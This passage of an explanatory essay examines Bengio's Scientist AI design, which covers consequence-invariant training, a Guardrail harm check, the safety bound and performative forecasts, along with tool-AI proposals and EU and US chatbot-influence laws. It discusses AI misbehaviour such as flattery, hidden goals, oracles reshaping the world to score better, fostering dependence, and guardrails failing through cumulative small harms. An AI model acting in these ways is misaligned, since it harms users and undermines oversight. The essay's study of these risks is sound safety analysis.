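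Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A friend who had made Alice the same promise might refuse one request at midnight but agree if she was still asking a week later. A developer could build the same delay into the assistant. The delay would help Alice only if nobody had trained or selected the assistant on how pleased she is with it. Otherwise, it would have learned to talk to her during that week in whatever way made her easiest to please.

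## Scientist AI and the attempt to build a predictor without goals

An assistant can learn to steer its users if developers train it on users' reactions or release whichever version gets the best reactions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build powerful AI without using those reactions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no preference about which of them come true. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build it.

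Scientist AI is roughly Karnofsky's tool reduced to the function that predicts outcomes. It leaves out the steps that work out what the user wants and pick the best action. A driver could ask it how likely a route is to take less than an hour, but it would not pick the route. Tallinn's worry was about the prediction function, so Bengio has to show that a very capable predictor need not have a goal.

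### LawZero's account of agency

In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors divided agency into three properties that come in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the ways a system can act on the world, and goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others. They argued that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to computing probabilities, and tries to eliminate the goals.

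On this account, a system has a goal if it breaks a symmetry between outcomes that nothing else distinguishes. A chess program does this because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not, but Bengio and colleagues say it has a preference if its designers give one class double weight. By this strict standard, a cancer screen that treats a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm would also have a preference. It would not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, however, because it doesn't respond to how its outputs affect patients.

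In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed measuring agency by how unlikely a system's achievements would be by chance. Suppose one Go move in a hundred is good, and a player needs a hundred good moves to win. A random player would win with probability 0.01^100, or 10^-200, so a system that wins regularly shows a great deal of agency. Bengio used the same arithmetic to argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous agent by accident.

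Abel and colleagues would object that an observer can attribute a goal to anything, even attributing to a rock the goal of convincing people it is a rock. By that reasoning, Scientist AI has the goal of being accurate. But the risk depends on what the system has to be accurate about. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio said that earlier researchers had imagined rewarding an oracle for predicting the future accurately. Such an oracle could improve its score by making the world easier to predict, for instance by getting everyone killed. A system that only has to explain a fixed set of past data gains nothing by changing the world.

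### Facts, claims and explanations

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal argument. It starts with the training data, which consists mostly of claims that may be false. A step called contextualization therefore rewrites each claim as a record that somebody made it, with the source and date, and keeps plain factual wording for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements.

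Suppose the data include a forum post that reads, "Quitting my job cured my insomnia." An ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences, whereas Scientist AI gets a record that a certain user posted the sentence on a certain day and has to explain why they posted it.

A component called the Explainer suggests explanations. Perhaps quitting did cure the insomnia, or the poster had been working nights, or the poster sells a course on quitting. The candidates must always include the claim itself, so the system has to estimate whether people's claims are true even in subjects such as psychology, where it has few verified facts to learn from.

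The Explainer only makes suggestions. A neural network called the Predictor decides how probable each one is. Given a statement y and some context x, it returns

`Q(y | x) ≈ P_0(y | x, D_n)`

Here D_n is the fixed set of n training records. P_0 is the prior, which assigns probabilities before the system sees any data and is meant to favour shorter explanations. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would assign to y after seeing the data. The Predictor only approximates it, because calculating it exactly would take far too much computing. For a hard question, the system can average the Predictor's answers over several sets of explanations and show those explanations to the user.

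Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, but its training gives it no incentive to flatter, because it isn't rewarded for kind or popular replies.

The design also requires statements that are true or false. "Red is the best color" is neither, so contextualization turns it into a record of somebody's preference. This is a problem for the woman who asks her assistant whether to leave her job. The Predictor could estimate the chance that she will sleep better within six months of resigning, or that she will run out of savings, but somebody or something has to work out what she wants in order to decide which of these questions to ask. An assistant would still need the line of Karnofsky's program that did this, which the Predictor leaves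 out.

### The software around the Predictor

The Scaffold is ordinary code that turns a user's request into queries, calls the Predictor and determines what to release. It may also use search engines or other AI models. LawZero describes the complete system as a generator that supplies creative ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. An assistant built this way could have one component that drafts replies and another that predicts their effects.

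Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold asks the Predictor whether doing so would make some specified harm H more likely. The Predictor is then acting as a Guardrail. It compares two futures, one in which the Scaffold releases the answer q and one in which it withholds it:

`increase = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))`

The context c can include earlier exchanges. The notation do(...) means the system considers the effects of an action instead of treating the action as evidence about the past. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.8 has a logit of about 1.39. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

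The Guardrail prefers some outcomes to others, and Bengio and his co-authors accept this. They aim to put every such preference in code that people can read, and to keep preferences out of the Predictor's weights, where nobody could find them.

### Training that ignores consequences

The main safeguard against hidden preferences is consequence-invariance. Training must never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or only desired by the developers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, but it can't score better by causing some of them.

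The paper also gives a mathematical version. Let σ be a relabelling that swaps some possible futures for others, leaves the past alone and preserves every probability under the prior. Write σQ for the Predictor after the same relabelling of its questions. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

`ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t-1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t-1))`

where ν(Q_t | Q_(t-1)) is the probability that a training step turns the Predictor Q_(t-1) into Q_t. If two futures looked alike beforehand, swapping them should make no difference to how training proceeds. A process that rewarded Predictors for bringing one of them about would break this rule, because the swap would change which Predictors got the reward.

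In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and each announced forecast affects its next step. To bring the marker to +5, a Predictor would have to push it right when it is below 5 and left when it is above 5. A Predictor that satisfies the invariance condition can't do this, because any pull towards +5 has to come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still pull the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

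The mathematical condition seems to have little direct bearing on human choices, because the options are rarely equally likely with the same consequences. Staying in a job and leaving it, for example, differ in how likely they are, given what the system knows about someone, and in what follows from them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the random noise in any future can be relabelled, so an objective that rewards a particular outcome will violate the condition somewhere. They also say that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain rule for later work. For now, the plain rule is more useful because engineers can check whether they are following it.

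The rule would have excluded both the reward from user ratings and the release decision behind the flattering GPT-4o update. It also excludes the product test that favoured the mistaken recommender in the gossip example, because developers may compare versions only on measures computed from the fixed data. This improves on giving a system a short planning horizon, which does not restrict how developers choose between versions.

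### What the rule costs

A Predictor trained this way can't learn from its mistakes while people are using it. If its answers about pensions confuse users, the developers may record this and add it to the data for a later training run, but the Predictor in use stays the same. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that incorporating new observations currently requires retraining or fine-tuning. He hopes to borrow methods from research on continual learning, which tries to let models absorb new information as it arrives.

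Later training runs could also restore the feedback loop between users and the model. The new data would include records of how users reacted to the last version, as ordinary facts, and the new Predictor would get better at forecasting such reactions. The design allows this because forecasting approval is different from being rewarded for it, but the developer would still end up with a very good model of what pleases people.

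The Predictor also has no memory. Its answer depends only on the current query, so it can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next. This is a sensible precaution, but the Scaffold can still give the Predictor a user model by adding saved notes about the user to each query.

So the design stops users' reactions from training the system, but those reactions can still influence it within a conversation. If the Scaffold passes on the woman's warm reactions to cautious advice, the loop that mediation theory helped to identify remains, even though nobody has rewarded the system for changing her and every estimate in the loop may be accurate.

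### The safety bound

Even without any reward for causing harm, training might produce a harmful Predictor by bad luck. The central theorem limits the chance of this. Call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe over the whole period of use, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and his co-authors group Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. They prove that at every training step t

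`P(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell`

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training can multiply this share by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

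The proof takes only a few lines, because the assumptions do most of the work:

- Training does not concentrate on the dangerous Predictors within a band, so C_bad is small. Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect this, but dangerousness could still be correlated by accident with something that training does favour.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, so R_shell is small. The argument is that serious harm needs many wrong safety judgements that fit together, and most patterns of error do not add up to a plan.
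- The Bayesian posterior would itself be safe behind the Guardrail. If it were not, a perfectly trained Predictor would be dangerous.
- Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to produce harm.

Bengio and colleagues say that they have not established the rarity claim for any specific scenario, and that nobody can compute either number in practice. In the interview, Bengio made the claim sound more obvious than it is by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Such a network can do very little harm, but mainly because it is incompetent. The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among untrained networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. Such accurate untrained networks are so uncommon that no one will find a highly accurate one by drawing networks at random, so we can learn little about them from ordinary random networks.

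The paper acknowledges that it needs this stronger claim and proposes a way to try to refute it. Researchers could train many Predictors, search for dangerous ones with similar losses, and reject the claim if they found many. Finding none would not prove the claim. The theorem is still useful because it specifies which quantities a sceptic could dispute.

### A forecast that changes the smoker

The design has a further problem with performative prediction, where an answer affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose a smoker asks how likely she is to quit this year. If she hears a number below 0.5, she loses confidence and quits with probability 0.2. If she hears 0.5 or more, she is encouraged and quits with probability 0.8. If she hears nothing, she quits with probability 0.35.

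The 2025 paper suggested making forecasts as if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the world. Such a forecast would be 0.35, which is correct only as long as nobody tells her, because hearing it lowers her chance to 0.2.

The 2026 version asks the Predictor a separate question for each possible announcement, and each has a single correct answer. The Scaffold then looks for an announcement that remains true after she has heard it:

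`q = Q(she quits | x, do(announce q))`

The last column of the table gives the average squared difference between the announcement and the outcome, counting quitting as 1 and not quitting as 0.

| Announced chance | Her chance after hearing it | Is the announcement accurate? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 0.35 | 0.2 | No | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | No | 0.25 |
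| 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.16 |

Suppose a user will quit with probability 0.2 if the system announces 0.2, and with probability 0.8 if it announces 0.8. The two predictions are equally accurate, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even though the user is four times as likely to quit if the system announces 0.8.

If discouragement worked better and left the smoker with only a 0.05 chance of quitting, announcing 0.05 would have an average squared error of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for announcing 0.8. A system rewarded for how its forecasts turned out would learn to discourage her, because a smoker who has given up trying is easier to predict. Consequence-invariant training matters here because it never rewards a system for how its forecasts turn out.

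For some people, no forecast would be accurate once they heard it. A contrary smoker might quit with probability 0.8 when told she probably won't, and with probability 0.2 when told she probably will. The paper allows the Scaffold to release the forecast that comes closest to being true, which for her is 0.5 and is off by 0.3. The Scaffold could also withhold the forecast, which seems better.

### Whose criteria decide

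Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between 0.2 and 0.8 to the Scaffold, which must use "explicit, audited criteria". Their example criteria include measures of accuracy, which can't settle this case, and a preference for the answer with the lower predicted risk of H.

Suppose the designers define H as still smoking at the end of the year. Withholding the forecast leaves that risk at 0.65, and announcing a forecast of 0.2 raises it to 0.8, an increase of about 0.77 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the Guardrail blocks the discouraging forecast and allows the encouraging one. The smoker would probably want this, so the example favors the design.

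But most designers would reserve H for disasters. If H doesn't include smoking, both forecasts are allowed and the code has to choose between them some other way. A program that tried numbers from 0 upwards and stopped at the first accurate one would discourage every smoker who asked by giving them the lower forecast. The requirement for explicit criteria is meant to prevent such accidents, but an auditor would first have to notice that a second accurate answer existed. The auditor couldn't tell this from the forecasting record, because 20% of the smokers who heard 0.2 would quit, as forecast.

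Bengio says these are not technical decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that society decides what level of risk is acceptable, and when an audience member asked about human values after his 2025 talk, he answered that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. That makes sense for bioweapons, but a parliament is unlikely to vote on how an assistant should choose between two true forecasts about one person's habits, so in practice the company that writes the Scaffold will decide.

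The smoker's own wishes are the obvious criterion for choosing between accurate forecasts, and nothing in the paper rules them out. They work in her case because she wants to quit. The woman who is unsure about her job might ask how likely she is to still be there in a year. If a high number would make her stay and a low one would make her start looking for another job, both answers would be accurate, and she has no settled aim for choosing between them. The Scaffold could tell her about both forecasts and explain that the answer depends on what she hears. This treats her with more respect, although the explanation would also affect what she does.

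The smoker example also shows that honesty guarantees little about a system's influence. Even if every number the system releases is true, a line of code the smoker has never seen may still determine how her year goes.

### What the argument leaves out

The 2026 paper covers one danger, that the Predictor itself develops a hidden goal. It excludes deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, and harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes. It also sets aside hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, and whether the designers chose the right H. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, repeats the main exclusions and describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

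Misuse is an important way Scientist AI could influence users. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could use it to write propaganda tailored to a particular audience. An honest forecast of how a voter will respond to each of ten messages would help a propagandist choose among them. They proposed having another instance of the Predictor block dangerous requests, but added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

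The theorem appears to cover gradual influence. In one of the paper's examples, a mental-health chatbot's replies pass through the Guardrail, and H is defined as severe harm to a large number of healthy users. Causing H would take many turns that each made a user slightly more vulnerable, and the Guardrail would have to misjudge every one. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, and a 1% chance of misjudging each turn, the chance of misjudging all 10,000 is 10^-20000.

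This figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. The paper describes that assumption as a rough illustration, and the theorem does not need it. But one false belief could cause all the mistakes. If the Predictor underestimates the harm of constant reassurance, it will probably do so for every user, and the chance of 10,000 errors is then closer to the chance of one. If the error comes from the training data, perhaps because people usually write about reassurance as kindness, the Bayesian posterior shares it. The theorem measures safety against that posterior, so the error would not count as a deviation.

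Harm may build up gradually even if the Guardrail makes no mistakes. Suppose the Guardrail blocks any reply that raises the log-odds of H by 0.1 or more, and each of the chatbot's replies raises them by 0.02. The Guardrail correctly allows every reply. If the increases add up, a user who starts with a 1% risk of H has a 7% risk after 100 replies and a 36% risk after 200.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, so they separately assume that the Bayesian posterior is safe over the whole period of use. The chatbot breaks that assumption, so the theorem does not show that it is safe. One solution they suggest is a running budget for risk. With a total allowance of 1, the chatbot would have to stop after 50 replies, when the risk had reached about 2.7%. But they leave the details to future work, and one option they mention, resetting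 the budget for each episode, would let the harm resume the next day.

A budget only counts progress towards a harm that somebody has defined, so it can miss subtler changes. The woman who has slowly become more cautious has suffered nothing that would be on a list of disasters. A designer could define H as a large change in a user's values, but would then have to say how much change is too much and which changes are welcome. The Guardrail does have a clear baseline for a single reply, which is to withhold it. But withholding a reply can fail someone asking for help at midnight, and the paper says that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

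The guarantee mostly doesn't cover gradual influence. The theorem applies if a Predictor would have to make a coordinated set of errors to let the influence through, but not if accurate judgements would let it through anyway or if nobody has listed the result as a harm.

### Objections and replies

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host raised an old worry that a system that can't run experiments will understand the world less well than one that can. The worry is partly justified, because passive observation often can't show whether one thing causes another. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how much it would learn from an experiment, so the Scaffold could propose experiments and the Guardrail could reject the dangerous ones. Scientist AI can also learn from records of what other agents tried. This answers most of the objection, but it relies on a system that acts to run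 the experiments.

Another doubt was whether habits learned from mathematics and program outputs would carry over to psychology and politics, where the data consist almost entirely of what people said. If they do not, Bengio expects the system to have low confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be a safe way to fail. But a misreading of people might not come with low confidence if most of the text supported it. After his 2025 talk, Bengio also said he could not completely rule out that the hidden statements would drift away from their ordinary meaning. A drift in the meaning of "this patient has a fever" would soon conflict with thermometer readings, but there is no such measurement for "this user is afraid of change", which is the sort of statement an adaptive assistant relies on.

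A harder technical problem is that the network might contain knowledge, or even a goal, that never appears in its explanations. The paper says its design only partly solves this. It argues that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the explanations or as a pattern of wrong answers about harm, and that training penalises wrong answers. This argument again depends on the rarity assumption.

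Wiblin, the podcast's host, writes in a summary of the episode that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than on paper, and fear that leading models will be too far ahead for it to matter. Bengio said that LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. In the meantime, LawZero plans to fine-tune existing models with the new objective and use them to monitor other companies' agents. Bengio acknowledged that the mathematical guarantees do not apply to a fine-tuned model, but he thinks it would probably still be more honest than current monitors. This is plausible, and experiments could test it fairly soon.

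### Turning the Predictor into an agent

The most awkward objection used to be that customers want agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that one way their design, Scientist AI, could go wrong is if someone turned it into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. This would put Karnofsky's loop over actions back around the prediction function.

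By April 2026, Bengio was presenting a plan to turn the predictor into an agent in much the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that choosing actions by these estimates produces an agent. He believes such an agent can keep the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor: a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. A year earlier, his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) had already described non-agentic AI as a possible starting point for safe agents.

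The main technical danger is that an agent searching hard for high-scoring actions will find the ones whose risks the Guardrail underestimates. Bengio proposes using one network as both agent and Guardrail. It would estimate how reliable its own judgements of harm are, and its training would keep the agent away from actions where those judgements are uncertain. This seems better than relying on a separate, weaker guard to check a clever agent. But the paper that followed in July puts agents outside its scope, and LawZero calls them a direction of current research, so the claim still has no published proof.

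If the proof is completed and correct, it would show that the agent has no goals except those its operators gave it, which would remove the danger that worried Yudkowsky most. But the operators' goals could still be bad for the user. A company could use the Predictor to pick whichever reply makes the woman most likely to come back tomorrow, and the Predictor's honest, accurate answers would make this method more effective. The Guardrail would block the reply only if somebody had decided that keeping her coming back was a harm.

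## Restricting AI to tools, or restricting its influence on users

Nobody has to use Bengio's design, and a company that can earn more from agents will probably build them. Governments could prevent this by restricting the kinds of AI that companies may build or sell, which would require a legal definition of a tool. They could also restrict how any AI, agent or not, may influence its users, which would require a legal definition of harmful influence. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to define such influence, mostly to protect children.

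### What the tool proposals would allow

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three. He would still allow "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three at that level and people can control it to a degree that matches its abilities.

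Aguirre's category is much broader than Karnofsky's because it allows tools to have goals and act on the world. A driverless car could qualify because it can only drive, even though it acts by itself. A chatbot that discusses any subject could also qualify because it waits for a question.

He proposes four measures. Companies would report how much computation they use, and governments would cap the amount used to train a model and the amount used to run it. Governments could enforce the caps through the few companies that make specialised AI chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours from that liability. Regulation would be stricter for riskier systems.

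A companion chatbot with a memory would easily pass under Aguirre's proposal. It can talk about anything, perhaps very intelligently, but its autonomy is low because it mostly answers messages. Storing a year of someone's confidences hardly changes this. The computation cap would stop its developers from using a model above the limit, but for reasons unrelated to companionship. Aguirre hopes that tools will empower people. A companion that makes its users dependent doesn't empower them, but none of his four measures specifically tests for dependence.

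Max Tegmark, another physicist, uses a looser definition of tool AI. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, he argued that the United States should not race China to build AGI, because nobody knows how to control it. He wanted both countries to develop tool AI under safety standards, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. He later told CNBC that a tool could have some agency, as a self-driving car does, if its makers could give very reliable guarantees of control.

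Whether an AI companion passed Tegmark's test would depend on what the standards measured. A company can have excellent control over a chatbot that its users feel unable to stop using. A test for loss of control would not detect this dependence, but a trial that followed users for several months might.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made a related proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building one general agent to do them all. Companies would instead develop many services, such as ones that translate text, design circuits or train other services. Each would have a bounded task and limited resources and time. Some services could be agents within those bounds. Drexler presented this mainly as a model of how AI might develop, so it didn't forbid anything.

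Each of a companion's replies fits this model because it takes a few seconds and ends, but the relationship with the user doesn't, because it may go on for years and nobody has specified what it should produce. To bound the relationship, a developer would have to limit the whole history, perhaps by erasing the companion's memory after each conversation. Companies have since trained a few general AI models and used them for many tasks, so such limits now have to come mostly from the software around the model.

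### Whether tools would give way to agents

Gwern doubts that any restriction to tools can last, partly because agents are worth more to their users. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a person takes a share h of the original time, and AI does the rest s times faster, then

`speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 - h)/s)`

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision (h = 0.5), even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the overseer.

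A human overseer may not make the process safer. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern says, players increasingly won because their opponents made human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. This is a problem for Karnofsky too, because he relied on users to check a tool's output.

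Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system better at inference. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better when acting would help. Researchers who analyse a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop it with a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Similarly, a system that chooses which data to collect can learn faster.

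Gwern's proof that an agent can match a tool's performance assumes, as Gwern says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only how well systems score on a task. The agent's extra options include harmful ones, so it could match the tool's score and still do far more damage when something goes wrong. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely or which training examples to use, so a law could allow them and still forbid the system to send an email.

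Collecting new data requires acting on something, which for an assistant may be the user. An assistant that picks each question by how much the answer will reveal should learn what the woman with the job wants much sooner than one that relies on what she volunteers. But its questions can change what she wants. A rule that allows a system only to display text would permit such questions, even though asking them is the sort of action that Gwern says improves inference.

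Both arguments look strong when applied to programming in late 2026. The leading companies sell their models as agents, and developers hand them jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Approving every step would use up much of the time saved. The agents also run the code they write, read the errors and look things up, which improves their answers. Agents are now common enough in consumer products that the Digital Fairness Act, an EU law proposed in November 2026, covers agents acting on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026).

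People still use AI for advice, however. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) writes that most teenagers have used an AI companion, and that they overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT, which they treat as a confidant. A trading firm loses money while its overseer thinks, so Amdahl's law gives it a reason to remove that person. A companion's developer has no such reason, because it often benefits when users stay longer. Competition then rewards influence over the user, and a chatbot can gain that influence without becoming more autonomous.

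Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Aguirre proposes strict liability to change the incentives behind that pressure. Suppose an agent would save a company $10 million a year compared with a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage to other people. If the company has to pay for the damage, the agent's expected cost is $20 million a year, and the tool is cheaper. But a company with only $500 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to $5 million and it will still choose the agent. Liability would therefore work better if the law also required insurance.

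An agent also adds little to some tasks. If the woman spends three weeks deciding whether to resign and ten minutes writing the letter, an agent that writes it for her saves ten minutes. She would lose almost nothing under a tool-only policy, but it also wouldn't protect her from bad influence while she was deciding.

### Laws about influence

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has applied since February 2025 and protects people of any age. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, and according to a recital, the provider need not have intended the harm.

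The same article bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An assistant that infers from a typed message that someone is exhausted is therefore outside the ban.

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, although the AI Act and the laws on digital services and data protection may apply. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers the existing rules insufficient.

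The EU KIDS Act would fill part of this gap for people under 18. It is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, 17 September 2026). According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Developers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring them afterwards. By default, the chatbots could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations.

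According to Tech Policy Press' *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026), these duties would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and requires much less. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for damages. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable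 rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part.

New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest. It restricts twelve kinds of chatbot feature for people under 18, including expressing human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattery, personal opinions and unsolicited questions about the user's feelings (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The chatbot may not encourage secrecy or self-harm, or put engagement ahead of its safety rules. Operators must treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult. The law can cover general-purpose assistants, because its definition does not require a product to be designed as a friend.

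New York's approach avoids a weakness in laws that regulate companions by product type. McStay criticises a British plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, because teenagers mostly confide in ChatGPT. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, similarly recommends regulating design features rather than content.

### Two rules about memory

The European and New York rules on memory come closest to regulating the user model directly. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. Each message might be harmless, but months of them may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people.

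The KIDS Act would bar an AI companion from using anything it learned in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. New York's law covers less information but makes no exception for good motives. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal life if the minor said it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session, though the law doesn't define "session".

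It can also be dangerous for a chatbot to forget what a user has told it. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York's law may prevent the chatbot from warning the child. The European exception would probably allow the warning, and it would let a chatbot remember that a child had talked about suicide the night before. But a provider that relies on the exception has to decide in advance which disclosures matter for safety, and might keep nearly all of them.

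Under either rule, an assistant can still form some model of its user, since a language model can infer a good deal about a child from a single conversation. But the rules should weaken the feedback loop between the assistant's advice and its model of the user, because the loop would restart with each conversation.

### Proving that influence was harmful

Suppose the woman resigned on her assistant's advice, regretted it and complained under Article 5. An investigator would have to show that the assistant used a manipulative technique, that the technique seriously impaired her ability to make an informed decision, and that it led her to resign when she otherwise would not have. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the assistant. The conversations were also private, and she may have liked the advice when she got it. Article 5 is better suited to a scam that deceives thousands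 of people in the same way than to a gradual change in one person.

Under the KIDS Act, an investigator would instead have to judge whether a design is likely to create dependence, without needing to find a child who is already dependent. Roeingh says the line between attachment and dependence is unclear, and that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. The research so far gives regulators limited help, because the longest controlled trial of chatbot use lasted four weeks and studied adults.

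*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and teenagers. Of those who used AI companions, 59% spent more time on them than they wanted to, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. That could mean that companions make teenagers unhappy, or that unhappy teenagers look for companions.

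New York makes breaches much easier to prove, because an investigator can read what the chatbot said. The law applies to features that produce a restricted behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, which leaves open whether a single reply is enough. If it is, hardly any operator could comply fully. Suppose a chatbot says something forbidden in one reply out of 10,000, and a child gets 50 replies a day. The chance of at least one violation within a year is

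`1 - 0.9999^18250 ≈ 84%`

A violation of New York's law could be as small as an AI saying "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be flattery or just encouragement. Evidence of a violation is therefore easy to find, but the violation may not involve the harm the law is meant to prevent. California's newer law, SB 1119, generally requires reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits. A careful company can use these to defend itself, but a regulator could end up only checking paperwork.

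Some critics prefer much narrower rules. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork, and recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Complying with a different definition of flattery in each state would be costly. But parental controls may not achieve much by themselves. In the French survey, only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% said they got no support.

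### Four systems under both approaches

The table shows how Aguirre's proposal and the influence laws would apply to four systems if the KIDS Act were already law and each system stayed below the computation cap.

| System | Tool-only policy | Influence laws | What the tool-only policy misses | What the influence laws miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Allows it, as it is narrow and passive | Leave it alone unless it manipulates drivers | Congestion it causes | Congestion it causes |
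| Companion chatbot with memory | Allows it, as it is general but passive | Limit simulated relationships and memory for minors | Dependence at any age | Gradual influence on adults |
| Coding agent | Restricts it if it is also general and highly intelligent | Mostly leave its actions alone | Damage by agents that work in one field | Damage to outsiders |
| Scientist AI adviser | Allows it, as it is general and intelligent but passive | Limit memory if minors can chat with it | Accurate forecasts that discourage people, and misuse | Accurate forecasts that discourage people, and most misuse |

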